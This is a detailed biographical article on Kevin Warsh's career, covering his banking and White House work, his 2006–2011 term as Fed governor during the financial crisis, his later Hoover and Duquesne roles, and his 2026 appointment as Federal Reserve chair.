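# Kevin Warsh: career from Morgan Stanley and the Bush White House to chair of the Federal Reserve

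## Education, Morgan Stanley and the Bush White House, to 2006

Kevin Warsh, a lawyer and former investment banker, became the 17th chair of the Federal Reserve on 22 May 2026. He had previously served on its governing board from 2006 to 2011, joining at 35 after almost seven years in Morgan Stanley's mergers department and four on the White House staff.

### How the Federal Reserve works

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) consists of a seven-seat Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The president nominates each governor, and the Senate confirms the nominee by simple majority. A full term lasts 14 years, and a governor who fills a vacant seat serves the rest of the predecessor's term. At Warsh's first confirmation hearing, in 2006, Senator Paul Sarbanes said Congress had made the terms long because it wanted governors to be independent enough to "call it as they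 see it" (transcript in Senate Banking Committee, *Senate Hearing 109-956*, 2007).

The chair of the Federal Reserve is one of its seven governors, but the Senate confirms the chair in a separate vote, for a four-year term. The Senate confirmed Warsh as a governor on 12 May 2026 and as chair the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Kevin Warsh takes oath of office as chairman* (2026). His term as chair runs to May 2030 and his seat on the board to January 2040.

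The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates. When every seat is filled, it has twelve voting members: the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents, who rotate annually. The chair has one vote. According to The Almanac, a local newspaper near Stanford University, the rest of the chair's power lies in persuading the other policymakers and explaining their decisions to Congress and the public.

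The committee votes on a target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. In 2006 the Fed steered this rate by buying or selling small amounts of government securities, which added cash to the banking system or removed it. Today the Fed relies mainly on the interest it pays banks on the money they keep with it, since a bank has little reason to lend to another bank for less. Rates on mortgages, business loans and bonds depend partly on where lenders expect the overnight rate to go. When the overnight rate rises, people and companies tend to borrow and spend less, which slows the rise in prices but can also lead to job losses. On 28 October 2026 the committee kept the target at 3¾ to 4 percent (Warsh 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*).

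Congress has given the Fed two goals for these decisions, stable prices and maximum employment, known together as the dual mandate. The law also mentions moderate long-term interest rates, as Warsh told the senators in 2006. A policymaker who puts more weight on preventing inflation, and so tends to favor higher rates, is called a hawk, and one who puts more weight on jobs and favors lower rates is called a dove. Gulf Today's *Fed chair nominee sparks relief rather than praise* (2026) reported that economists were still debating which of the two Warsh was, twenty years after he first joined the board.

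### Stanford and Harvard

Warsh grew up in Loudonville, near Albany, New York, and earned a degree in public policy with honors from Stanford in 1992. His studies emphasized economics and statistics, according to Federal Reserve History's *Kevin M. Warsh*, a biography by the Fed's board. Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the 2006 hearing, mistakenly introduced him as an honors graduate in economics. Neither Warsh nor Jerome Powell, his predecessor as chair, has a formal economics degree, as Fox Business' *Who is Kevin Warsh* noted.

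As a student, Warsh helped economists at the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning think tank at Stanford, build computer models. He considered staying on for a doctorate in economics, but his father insisted on law school. His lasting Stanford connections included John Cogan, a Hoover senior fellow who mentored him, and David Brady of the business school, with whom he worked, according to Stanford Magazine's *The Governor Is In* (2007). Fortune (2026) reports that Condoleezza Rice also taught him there. She was national security adviser by the time Warsh reached the White House, and he told senators in 2026 that without her guidance he would probably not have been sitting before them. After 2011 he returned to Hoover as a fellow.

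Warsh became chair of Stanford's student senate in May 1991 after a hotly contested election. He told the campus newspaper that he would run the process and leave the substance to the senators. The Almanac quotes him as saying, "I do not have an agenda." He also belonged to The Stanford Review, a student paper that counts him among its alumni.

Warsh graduated cum laude from Harvard Law School in 1995. He focused on the overlap of law with economics and regulation, and took courses at Harvard Business School and MIT's Sloan School of Management in market economics and debt capital markets, where companies and governments raise money by selling bonds. He then joined an investment bank, where these courses were more relevant than they would have been at a law firm.

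### Morgan Stanley

Bankers in a mergers and acquisitions department advise companies on buying another company, selling themselves or selling a division. They estimate what the target is worth, usually by projecting its earnings and comparing it with similar companies, and work out whether the buyer should pay in cash, shares or borrowed money. Then they help negotiate the price and win approval from shareholders and competition authorities. The bank earns most of its fee when the deal closes.

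Published accounts disagree on whether Warsh joined the department in New York in 1995 or in August 1996. His own testimony supports 1995. In February 2006 he said under oath that he had spent "nearly 7 years" at the bank, which he left in February 2002. A start in August 1996 would make that only five and a half years, while a start soon after law school comes much closer. The Federal Reserve's official biographies, *Kevin M. Warsh* (2009) and *Kevin Warsh, Chairman* (2026), also give 1995, but they probably rest on his own account and add little independent support.

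Those biographies give few details of his work at Morgan Stanley. According to the 2009 version, he advised companies in manufacturing, basic materials, professional services and technology, and arranged sales of bonds and shares, but it names no client or deal. The New Republic's *Another Suspect Bushie*, a hostile article published in March 2006, gives more detail. Its main source was Tom Clayton, a friend who had sat across from Warsh in their first year at the bank. Clayton recalled that Warsh worked mostly on technology mergers, and said the job required corporate finance and accounting but not "advanced education in economics".

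Warsh had reached the grade of executive director by the time he left Morgan Stanley. The title did not mean that he ran the mergers department, although Shelby's description of him as "the Executive Director" of the department suggests it. He spent most of his time at the bank as an associate and then a vice president, junior positions with a good deal of spreadsheet and presentation work. According to Clayton, the promotion that mattered was from executive director to managing director, because nearly everyone moved through the earlier grades in lockstep. Clayton, a friend of Warsh, also said that he was often at the top of his class in evaluations. An unnamed former colleague told The New Republic that he was "all form, no substance".

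On 11 September 2001 Warsh was in a staff meeting at the bank's headquarters in Times Square. He walked home and waited for news of the 3,700 Morgan Stanley employees who worked in the World Trade Center. He told Stanford Magazine that he was surprised when the White House later called to offer him a job, but that the attacks had made him more open to it.

### The National Economic Council

President Bill Clinton created the National Economic Council (NEC) in 1993 to coordinate economic policy across the government. Its staff collect the positions of the Treasury and other departments and agencies, try to reconcile them, and bring the president a decision to make. The older Council of Economic Advisers is instead staffed by professional economists who supply the president with analysis.

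Warsh joined George W. Bush's National Economic Council in 2002 as its executive secretary and as special assistant to the president for economic policy. In the second role he covered domestic finance (banking, securities, insurance and consumer protection). Dylan Glenn, a friend and fellow staff member, told The New Republic that it fell to people like Warsh to "communicate the president's wishes throughout the government" and to build agreement among lower-level officials. A White House spokesman accepted that account but added that Warsh had also helped to develop policy, much as a senior congressional aide might.

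He arrived during a run of accounting scandals. The energy company Enron had collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from its investors, and in the summer of 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted to billions of dollars in false profits. Warsh worked on the administration's response and represented it in negotiations over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Bush signed that July. The act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports personally, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones. Managers must assess each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must check that assessment. The act also bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created a board to inspect auditors. Shelby later credited Warsh with directing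 policy on the law's implementation, terrorism insurance, and the regulation of government-sponsored enterprises such as the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Warsh was also the administration's chief liaison to the independent financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock and bond markets, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. The president appoints the heads of these agencies but does not direct their daily work, so the White House has to persuade them when it wants something. Through this work, Warsh also took part in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brings together the Treasury secretary and the chairs of the Fed, the SEC and the futures regulator. The Fed's 2026 biography lists him as a member of the group, but he described himself more accurately in his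 *Statement of Kevin M. Warsh* (2006) as a "staff participant".

Through this work he came to know the Fed from outside. Senator Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, told the 2006 hearing that Warsh had worked closely with Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, and with Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed. He had also helped the economist Ben Bernanke prepare for a confirmation hearing. By July 2005 the press was reporting that the White House was considering Warsh for a seat on the Fed's board.

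### The 2006 nomination

Bush nominated Warsh and Randall Kroszner, a 43-year-old economist at the University of Chicago, as governors of the Federal Reserve on 27 January 2006. Bernanke was about to succeed Greenspan as chair. *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (Bush, 2006) named Warsh to the seat Bernanke had held as a governor, with a term to January 2018. At 35, Warsh would be the youngest governor in the Fed's history.

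Unlike Kroszner's nomination, Warsh's drew considerable criticism. Preston Martin, a former Fed vice chairman appointed by Ronald Reagan, said that Warsh was "not a good idea" and that he would vote against him if he sat on the committee. Warsh would be one of only two governors on the seven-member board without a doctorate in economics. Both points come from a Bloomberg report quoted in *Cronyism in a cabinet agency is one thing, but the Fed?* (Benen, 2006).

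The New Republic made the fullest case against Warsh, comparing him with earlier nominees whom critics had doubted. Lawrence Lindsey was 36 when the first President Bush chose him in 1991, but he had a Harvard doctorate and had taught economics there. Roger Ferguson, who came from the consulting firm McKinsey in 1997, also had a Harvard doctorate and had been a partner, the firm's highest rank. Warsh had neither a doctorate nor that seniority, and two economists who had served in the Bush administration said they did not know him or could not recall dealing with him. The magazine also pointed to the more than $165,000 that his father-in-law, the cosmetics heir Ronald Lauder, had given to Republican committees since 2002. It warned that governors who knew little monetary economics would defer to the chair when they ought to restrain him, and that each weak appointment would make the next one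 easier.

Supporters answered that the board had plenty of economists but too little knowledge of markets. Warsh himself argued that capital markets are "the transmission mechanism for monetary policy". The Fed moves one overnight rate, and bond buyers, banks and investors turn that into the rates everyone else pays. Someone who has worked among them may see sooner when this process is going wrong. Market prices also carry information about the economy before official statistics do, as Warsh stressed at the hearing. The Fed also supervises banks, and even The New Republic conceded that his background was relevant to that work.

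This was a good argument for having a market specialist on the board but a weaker one for choosing Warsh, because advising technology companies on mergers is quite different from working in the money and bond markets through which the Fed acts. His contacts may have mattered more than his technical knowledge. Bernanke later wrote that Warsh's political and market savvy and his many Wall Street contacts "would prove to be invaluable".

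The Senate Banking Committee questioned Warsh, Kroszner and a nominee for the Council of Economic Advisers together on 14 February 2006. Nobody pressed Warsh on his age or training. Schumer introduced him warmly, and another Democrat, Thomas Carper, read an email from a former Democratic aide who called him "remarkably balanced". Sarbanes asked how two members of the president's economic team would become independent of the president. Warsh replied that the new role was "dramatically different" and that markets had to believe the Fed's judgments were impartial.

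Warsh was cautious on monetary policy. The Fed had no official numerical goal for inflation at the time, and Bernanke was known to favor one. Warsh said that a target range might be a useful next step if it served as an objective and left policymakers free to use their judgment. Asked why wages had lagged behind productivity, or output per hour worked, he blamed rising health care costs, the war on terrorism and the corporate scandals. The New Republic wrote that few economists accepted the last two explanations. In the same answer, he said that productivity growth had nearly doubled after 1995, but called it "extremely difficult for policymakers to rely on" such gains continuing. Two decades later, he argued for lower interest rates because he expected artificial intelligence to raise productivity.

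The longest exchange concerned bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators were preparing new international rules, Basel II, that would tie the required amount more closely to each bank's own estimates of risk. In a trial run, required capital fell by 15.5 percent overall and by nearly half at one bank. Warsh called the results a surprise. He supported two sensible precautions, running the old and new rules side by side for a time and keeping the leverage ratio, a simpler minimum that compares capital with total assets however safe they seem. He also told the committee that American financial institutions were "exceptionally well-capitalized generally", that low interest rates and low inflation made the rise in house prices unsurprising, and that the existing system of regulators did not need replacing. But he urged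 regulators to find out who was bearing the risk in complex new financial products. Kroszner's answers were much the same, and no senator on the committee challenged either man's view of the housing market.

The committee approved both nominees by 20 votes to 0 on 16 February, and the full Senate confirmed them by voice vote the next day. A voice vote leaves no tally of individual votes, so it shows only that nobody insisted on one, though the Washington Examiner's *Who is Kevin Warsh* takes it to mean that no senator voted against him. Vice President Dick Cheney administered the oath on 24 February, four weeks after the nomination, according to the Federal Reserve's *Kevin M. Warsh sworn in as member of the Board of Governors* (2006).

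## Fed governor in the financial crisis, 2006 to 2011

Warsh served on the board for five years, and his most important work there was informal. Bernanke was an academic economist with few contacts in finance, so Warsh talked to bank executives and investors and told him what he heard. Don Kohn, the Fed's vice chair, who had the office next door, said in The Irish Times' *Kevin Warsh profile* (2026) that Warsh knew when these people "were arguing their book", or pushing whatever suited their own investments, and when they had good information. David Wessel's history of the crisis, *In Fed We Trust* (2009), names Warsh, Bernanke, Kohn and Geithner as the "Four Musketeers" who led the Fed's response.

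As administrative governor, Warsh oversaw the board's staff, operations and finances, according to Federal Reserve History. He also represented the board in Asia and in the Group of Twenty (G-20), a forum of large economies.

### Warnings and reassurance in 2007

By early 2007 many Americans with poor credit were falling behind on their home loans, known as subprime mortgages. More than 25 subprime lenders went bankrupt in February and March. Banks had packaged these loans into bonds and sold them around the world, and few people knew who would bear the losses.

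Warsh gave his main speech on financial risk, *Market Liquidity* (2007), on 5 March. An asset is liquid if its owner can sell it quickly without pushing down the price. Warsh argued that liquidity depends on confidence, because investors trade freely when they believe they can measure the risks and stop when they cannot. He warned that confidence could turn into complacency and that liquidity could then "falter unexpectedly", much as happened five months later.

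The rest of the speech was more reassuring. Warsh credited new financial products with spreading risk among more investors. Two-year Treasury bonds were paying slightly more than ten-year ones, which had often happened before a recession, but he thought the signal was weaker this time because low uncertainty about growth and inflation was holding down long-term rates. A recession began that December. He acknowledged that "the risk must rest somewhere", and named hedge funds as buyers of the riskiest pieces of packaged corporate loans. In the mortgage market, the big banks still carried much of the risk because they had kept large holdings of mortgage bonds or promised to support the funds that bought them.

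On 11 July 2007 Warsh testified to a House committee about hedge funds. In his prepared statement, *Hedge funds* (2007), he said that falling prices for risky debt did not appear to have significantly strained the financial system so far. He also said that "we don't see any immediate systemic risk issues". Before his confirmation as chair, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in which Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, criticized him for this remark. She dated it to August 2007, but the transcript, the House Financial Services Committee's *Hedge Funds and Systemic Risk* (2007), shows that he made it in July. The difference matters because lending between banks seized up on 9 August, and in July many officials, including Bernanke, still expected the subprime trouble to stay contained.

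Warsh also described in the statement what Fed examiners had found in 2006. Large banks needed better ways to add up their exposures across the whole firm and to prepare for a long period when assets were hard to sell. Both weaknesses did great damage in 2008. Warsh said supervisors were following up on them, but he maintained that the best check on hedge funds was the caution of the banks that lent to them.

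### Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG

The investment bank Bear Stearns relied on short-term loans secured on its bonds, and in the second week of March 2008 its lenders stopped renewing them. The Fed kept it going with an emergency loan until the weekend, when JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it. Warsh helped arrange the sale. JPMorgan did not want about $30 billion of Bear's riskier assets, so the New York Fed took control of them and lent more than $28 billion to finance them. The Fed eventually recovered this loan with interest.

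In September officials tried and failed to find a buyer for Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank. On Sunday 14 September the governors prepared for its collapse by letting other securities dealers borrow from the Fed against a much wider range of assets. Dealers could now offer as collateral almost anything that private lenders in the main overnight market accepted. Lehman filed for bankruptcy the next day.

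The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold protection against losses on mortgage bonds, and as those bonds lost value its trading partners demanded cash that it did not have. On 16 September the board authorized a loan of up to $85 billion, secured on all of AIG's assets, and took a 79.9 percent stake for the government. The Federal Reserve's record of the meeting shows that Warsh voted in favor. His vote was needed because the law required five votes for such a loan and the board had only five members that month.

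Warren has also questioned an email that Warsh sent Dan Jester that day, during the FOMC meeting, about how much cash AIG needed. Jester, a former Goldman Sachs banker working for the Treasury on contract, still owned Goldman shares. He recommended $85 billion, the amount the Fed lent that evening. Goldman was one of AIG's major trading partners and stood to gain from the rescue. Jester's shares were a conflict of interest, but the email shows only that Warsh was collecting an estimate, which is weak evidence that either man chose the figure to help Goldman.

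### Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs

Lehman's failure made lenders wary of the two largest remaining investment banks, Goldman Sachs and Warsh's former employer Morgan Stanley. William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, told the FOMC on 16 September that investors saw "much more risk" in both firms' debt than they had two days earlier, according to Crane Data.

Warsh first tried to find them partners. Merging with a commercial bank would have given an investment bank steadier funding, because insured depositors are much less likely to withdraw their money in a panic than overnight lenders are. According to Roger Lowenstein's *The End of Wall Street* and Andrew Ross Sorkin's *Too Big to Fail*, Warsh proposed that Morgan Stanley merge with Wachovia, the country's fourth-largest bank. He also suggested to Gary Cohn, Goldman's president, that Goldman merge with Citigroup,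 and urged Robert Steel, Wachovia's chief executive, to sell to Goldman. Steel had sat beside Warsh at the July 2007 hearing as a Treasury official.

None of these mergers happened. Wachovia had large mortgage losses and would have been a dangerous partner. By 28 September it was close to running out of cash, and the board, again with Warsh's vote, supported an exception to the rule that the deposit insurer must handle a failing bank in the cheapest way. Wells Fargo eventually bought Wachovia.

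Instead, on Sunday 21 September, the board let Goldman and Morgan Stanley become bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. The Fed had been lending to investment banks since March, but only through a temporary program. The new status gave the two firms lasting access to Fed loans through their banks and made it easier to build up deposits. The board also agreed to lend to their securities businesses in New York and London during the transition. In return, the firms accepted the Fed's supervision and had two years, with possible extensions, to sell businesses that bank holding companies may not own. The board skipped the usual five-day antitrust wait (Federal Reserve, *Board announces that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley transactions may be consummated*, 2008). The most valuable benefit was probably the signal to lenders that the government stood behind both firms.

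Each firm then received $10 billion of capital from the Treasury. Warren added in her second letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published in April 2026, that Morgan Stanley drew $2 trillion from the Fed and Goldman $589 billion. These totals include each renewal of an overnight loan as a new loan. Morgan Stanley owed at most about $107 billion at any one time.

Warsh obtained an ethics waiver to deal directly with Morgan Stanley, according to Warren, who cites Sorkin's book. It is less clear why he needed one, since the standard federal rule on dealing with a former employer covers only the first year after leaving, and he had left more than six years earlier. A remaining financial interest in the firm, or concern about appearances, would explain it. Warren asked the Fed for the waiver documents in her April letter. The board's record shows that Warsh helped negotiate Morgan Stanley's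 application and also voted on it.

### Inflation and the FOMC transcripts

The Fed publishes full transcripts of FOMC meetings after about five years, and those from Warsh's term are the main evidence for his reputation as a hawk. In January 2007 he told the committee that he was "much more concerned about inflation prospects than about growth". He was wrong about growth, but consumer price inflation roughly doubled that year, to about 4 percent, largely because of energy and food. *Deep dive on Kevin Warsh* (investingLive, 2026), a critical selection from the transcripts, incorrectly says that inflation receded after he spoke.

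He kept to this view as the economy weakened. In April 2008 he voted to cut the federal funds rate to 2 percent but wanted the committee to signal a pause. In June, with oil near $140 a barrel, he said inflation was still the greater risk because he expected higher energy prices to push up other prices. Kohn, Janet Yellen and another governor, Frederic Mishkin, disagreed. They pointed out that inflation excluding food and energy had not risen and that the public still expected inflation to stay low. But most of the committee was closer to Warsh's view, according to an account quoted on the economics blog Uneasy Money.

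The FOMC met on 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy and hours before the AIG loan. Bernanke arrived late and told his colleagues that markets were under "very significant stresses", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed’s struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014). Warsh had spent the weekend working on the crisis, but said, "I'm still not ready to relinquish my concerns on the inflation front." The committee voted unanimously to keep its target interest rate at 2 percent.

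Unemployment was then about 6 percent, and consumer prices had risen more than 5 percent in a year. By the following July prices were about 2 percent lower than a year earlier, and in October 2009 unemployment reached 10 percent. The committee could not have known those figures, and its latest inflation data were for the summer, when oil prices peaked. But this is only a partial excuse, because Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Reserve Bank, had the same data and argued for a quarter-point cut that day, according to BuzzFeed. Warsh also knew more than most of his colleagues about the state of the banks.

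He supported lower rates that autumn with reservations. In December he said that cutting them to zero might "further degrade the functioning of financial markets", because money market funds and other lenders would earn almost nothing, but he voted for the cut. Bloomberg's *What to Expect From Kevin Warsh at the Federal Reserve* (2026) notes that he backed the emergency cuts while warning about inflation.

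Warsh never cast a dissenting vote. No governor voted against an interest rate decision between 2005, the year before he joined, and September 2024, when Michelle Bowman did. His warnings therefore did less harm than critics sometimes imply, although a committee that values consensus may move more slowly when a member close to the chair is reluctant.

In her letter, Warren accuses Warsh of wanting to raise rates on struggling families in 2009 and 2010. In September 2009, with unemployment near 10 percent, he did say the Fed should be ready to raise rates, and faster than it had in the past. He was more conditional in the November 2010 speech she quotes, saying the Fed would have reason to reconsider its policy if people began to expect materially higher inflation. They did not, and inflation excluding food and energy was below 1 percent at the time.

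### Quantitative easing and forward guidance

On 16 December 2008 the FOMC cut its federal funds rate target to a range of 0 to ¼ percent. It could not go much lower, because savers can hold cash, which pays zero. The economy was still shrinking, so the Fed turned to lowering long-term rates. Michael Gapen, then on the Fed's staff, recalled in Treasury & Risk's *How quantitative easing came to be* (2014) that within three months officials went from debating a quarter-point change to asking, "Is a trillion dollars of bond purchases enough?"

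In quantitative easing (QE), a central bank buys large amounts of bonds with money it creates by crediting the sellers' banks, which raises bond prices. A bond's payments are fixed, so a buyer who pays more for it earns a lower return, and rates on mortgages and company debt tend to follow. The sellers may also use their cash to bid up shares and other assets. The Fed began its first round in November 2008, expanded it in March 2009, and bought about $1.7 trillion of bonds, mostly mortgage bonds. Warsh described himself as its co-author under Bernanke in a speech on QE (Warsh 2018).

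Forward guidance works by changing what lenders expect the overnight rate to be. If they expect it to stay at 2 percent for five years, they will want about 2 percent on a five-year loan. If the Fed convinces them that it will stay at zero for two years before rising to 2 percent, the average they expect over the five years falls to 1.2 percent, and borrowing becomes cheaper immediately. The Fed did this when it said that rates would probably stay exceptionally low "for an extended period". As chair, Warsh has cut back on such statements.

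### QE2

By the autumn of 2010 the recession had been over for more than a year, but unemployment was still above 9 percent and inflation was very low. On 3 November the FOMC announced a second round of purchases, soon known as QE2. It planned to buy $600 billion of Treasury securities by the end of June 2011, about $75 billion a month, to push down long-term interest rates. The Federal Reserve (2010) reported ten votes in favor, including Warsh's, and one against, from Thomas Hoenig, president of the Kansas City Reserve Bank.

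Warsh had told Bernanke at the meeting that this was "not my preferred path forward". He thought the Fed was taking on work that belonged to Congress and the president. His model was Jean-Claude Trichet, head of the European Central Bank, who had waited until late one Sunday night that spring to act on Europe's debt crisis, so that governments would have to act first. Warsh also worried about relying on a weaker dollar, and doubted that a stock market rally would last if it came mostly from the Fed.

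The economist Scott Sumner quotes these remarks at length in The Money Illusion's *Warsh on fiscal and monetary policy* and calls Warsh's reasoning poor. Some of his attack is about tone, but he makes a strong legal point that Congress gave the Fed its two goals without an exception for when other policymakers fail to act. Waiting would also have worked only if Congress responded. Voters gave Republicans control of the House on the first day of the meeting, so a quick agreement with President Barack Obama on economic policy was unlikely.

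Warsh still planned to vote yes, more out of loyalty to the chair than agreement with the policy. He told Bernanke that he was "awed by the burdens you are confronting" and did not want to undermine the program's chance of success, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

Five days after the vote, Warsh made his doubts public in an article for The Wall Street Journal and in a New York speech, *Rejecting the Requiem* (2010). In the article he argued that government spending and monetary policy were both too loose, and criticized creeping trade protectionism. In the speech he said he was "less optimistic than some" that more purchases would have significant, durable benefits, and raised the possibility of stopping before $600 billion, as Fortune's *Ben Bernanke, politician?* (2010) reported. Such comments could weaken QE2, because bond prices depend partly on whether investors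 expect the Fed to finish its purchases.

Later evidence suggests that QE2 helped modestly. In an August 2012 speech, Bernanke cited research estimates that it had lowered ten-year Treasury rates by 0.15 to 0.45 percentage points, and a Fed estimate that the first two rounds together had added more than two million jobs. He was defending his own program, and the jobs figure depends on a model of what would have happened without the purchases. Market rates alone cannot settle whether QE2 helped. Ten-year rates rose after the announcement, but investors had expected the purchases for months and the outlook for growth was improving.

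The inflation that Warsh feared did not last. Consumer price inflation reached almost 4 percent in September 2011 as oil and food became more expensive, then fell and stayed mostly below the Fed's 2 percent goal for the rest of the decade. Warsh had believed that the crisis and bad government policy had permanently raised unemployment, so that inflation would return while many people were still out of work. The Fed's staff also thought that the lowest unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation had risen, but they expected less inflation than he did. By 2020 unemployment had fallen to 3.5 percent with inflation still low, as Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Warsh’s Old Forecasts Show How He Formed His Views on Inflation* points out. His argument that QE2 would do little good is harder to dismiss than his forecast that it would do harm.

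### Resignation

Warsh announced on 10 February 2011 that he would leave the board at the end of March, almost seven years before his term expired. He did not cite a policy disagreement in his letter to Obama, and wrote that he was "honored to have served at a time of great consequence", according to HousingWire. It also reported that he had been the only governor to question QE2.

Many observers concluded that Warsh had resigned over QE2. Bernanke rejected this in his memoir, *The Courage to Act* (2015), and people had widely expected Warsh to leave as early as July 2009, long before the program began. But Warsh himself connected the two in his 2018 speech, when he spoke of his decision "to get off the boat" once the waters had calmed and the Fed had launched QE2. Most likely he had already planned to go, and the new purchases gave him little reason to stay.

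## Investor, Stanford fellow and critic of the Fed, 2011 to 2025

After leaving the Fed, Warsh spent fifteen years at Stanford and in private finance. He used his Stanford title in public but earned most of his income from an investment firm.

### Stanford, Duquesne and two boards

Warsh was the Shepard Family Distinguished Visiting Fellow in Economics at the Hoover Institution. The Stanford Daily's *Trump nominates Hoover Fellow Kevin Warsh ’92 as next Federal Reserve chair* (2026) dates the fellowship to 2011, but UPS's *Kevin M. Warsh* gives 2012. According to the Hoover Institution, he joined its groups on energy, digital currency and fiscal policy, and in 2022 wrote a paper on economic governance with his old mentor John Cogan. From 2011 he was also a lecturer and visiting scholar at Stanford's Graduate School of Business.

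In the same year he joined Duquesne Family Office, which manages Stanley Druckenmiller's fortune. Druckenmiller is known for betting on broad movements in currencies, interest rates and shares, so a former Fed governor's judgment was useful to him. The Federal Reserve describes Warsh as a partner in the firm. He jokingly called the work his "day job", according to InvestmentNews' *Kevin Warsh would be the richest Fed chair ever, disclosures show*. His financial disclosure to the Office of Government Ethics lists $10.2 million in consulting fees from Duquesne, compared with salaries of $150,000 from Hoover and $20,000 from the business school. Three other investment firms, GoldenTree, Cerberus and Heitman, paid him a total of almost $3 million.

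Warsh also sat on two corporate boards. He became a director of the parcel carrier UPS in 2012 and served on its pay and governance committees. In October 2019 he joined the board of Coupang, an online retailer that does most of its business in South Korea. Financial News (2026) put his stake in Coupang at about 459,000 shares. He left both boards in May 2026, when the Senate confirmed him as Fed chair.

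His November 2025 article in The Wall Street Journal identified him as a former Fed governor and a Hoover fellow but did not mention Duquesne. His tie to the firm was relevant to readers because an investment firm can gain or lose a great deal from the interest rate policy he was discussing.

### The Bank of England review

In March 2014 Andrew Tyrie, chairman of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked why the Bank of England did not publish transcripts of its interest rate meetings, as the Fed does. The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) recorded its discussions only to help staff write the minutes, and the staff then deleted the recordings. On 30 April the Bank announced in *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings* (2014) that Warsh would review the practice. LSE traces the review to Tyrie's questions.

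For his report, Warsh (2014), *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, he listened to recordings and interviewed everyone who had served on the committee since 2007. He considered openness useful only when it helps a central bank make good decisions, explain them, answer for them and leave an honest record. He imagined that if a committee met on live television, its members would read from cautious scripts or play to the cameras, after settling the real argument in private. Research on committees suggests that outside scrutiny makes people prepare more carefully, but also makes them less willing to depart from the majority and risk looking wrong.

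The MPC met over two days each month. On the first day, members discussed the data freely, tested rival explanations and accepted criticism. On the second, each member explained his or her vote in a fairly formal statement, often choosing evidence to support it. Warsh called the first day inquiry and the second advocacy, terms he took from management research. He argued that transcripts of the second day would do little harm, because most members had already made up their minds, but that transcripts of the first might stop people from thinking aloud. He recommended that the Bank publish the second day's transcripts after five to ten years, together with the main staff briefings, and that it neither record nor transcribe the first day.

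Until 1993 most participants in the FOMC, Warsh's former committee, believed that their words would stay private. Congress then pressed the Fed to publish transcripts, including those of meetings as far back as 1976, which let researchers compare how members spoke before and after. Warsh agreed with much of this research that publication had made debate less robust and encouraged prepared speeches. But he thought members had also become more deferential to the chair, which makes it hard to say how much of the change was due to the transcripts.

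Warsh wanted the Bank of England to explain its decisions sooner. When its Monetary Policy Committee left policy unchanged, it issued a statement less than 5 percent of the time, and the public waited about two weeks for the minutes. Warsh proposed publishing a short explanation with the votes as soon as possible after each meeting, followed later by fuller minutes that included the arguments from the meeting's first day. He also proposed eight meetings a year instead of twelve, since four weeks of new data rarely change the outlook.

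The Bank of England (2014) accepted Warsh's recommendations on 11 December, the day it published the review. It chose an eight-year delay for transcripts, starting with the March 2015 meeting. From August 2015 it would also release the minutes together with each decision, which went further than he had asked. The change to eight meetings a year needed an act of Parliament, because the law required monthly meetings. The *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* replaced "once a month" with "8 times in each calendar year", and the new schedule began that September, according to the Bank of England's *Confirmation of changes to the Monetary Policy Committee meeting schedule* (2016).

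The Bank of England publishes the transcripts under its own commitment, and it released those for 2016 in January 2025 (Bank of England's *2016 Monetary Policy Committee documentation* (2025)). The Group of Thirty's biography, *Kevin Warsh*, therefore overstates Parliament's role by crediting it with adopting the report's recommendations.

The economists Charles Goodhart, Barry Eichengreen and Petra Geraats criticized the Bank's plans, according to the Centre for Macroeconomics. One drawback is that the published transcripts contain mostly settled positions. The discussion in which members may have changed each other's minds survives only in the minutes, as a summary that historians cannot check.

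An academic index that Warsh used also gave the Bank a lower score because it did not regularly indicate its future moves, but he did not recommend that it start doing so.

### His case against the Fed

Warsh gave the fullest version of his criticism on 25 April 2025, in the annual lecture of the Group of Thirty, a body of financiers and academics to which he belonged. He replaced the first-choice speaker, who had withdrawn to become a prime minister. This was evidently Mark Carney of Canada, who had commissioned the 2014 review as governor of the Bank of England. Jon Hilsenrath, who covered the Fed for The Wall Street Journal during and after the crisis, called the lecture an important critique (Hilsenrath (2025), in *Squaring the accounts of Kevin Warsh*).

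In 2025 the Fed's balance sheet, the assets it holds, stood at about $7 trillion, nearly ten times its size when Warsh joined in 2006. In *Commanding Heights*, Warsh (2025) still defended the bond purchases of 2008, but argued that the Fed should have reversed course once the crisis was over. He told the audience that he had disagreed with QE2 and resigned soon after, but did not mention that he had voted for it.

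He objected mainly that the purchases made government borrowing cheaper, which made it easier for Congress to spend. Economists have long worried about "fiscal dominance", in which heavy public debt stops a central bank from raising rates. Warsh thought the nearer danger was the opposite, a central bank so large that it effectively decides how much the government can spend. He also argued that each intervention leaves more debt behind, so the next shock does more damage and the Fed has to do still more.

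He also thought the gains went to the wrong people, because higher prices for bonds and shares help those who own them. In his November article, *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership*, Warsh (2025) wrote that money was too easy on Wall Street and credit too tight on Main Street, and that the Fed's balance sheet was designed for the biggest firms.

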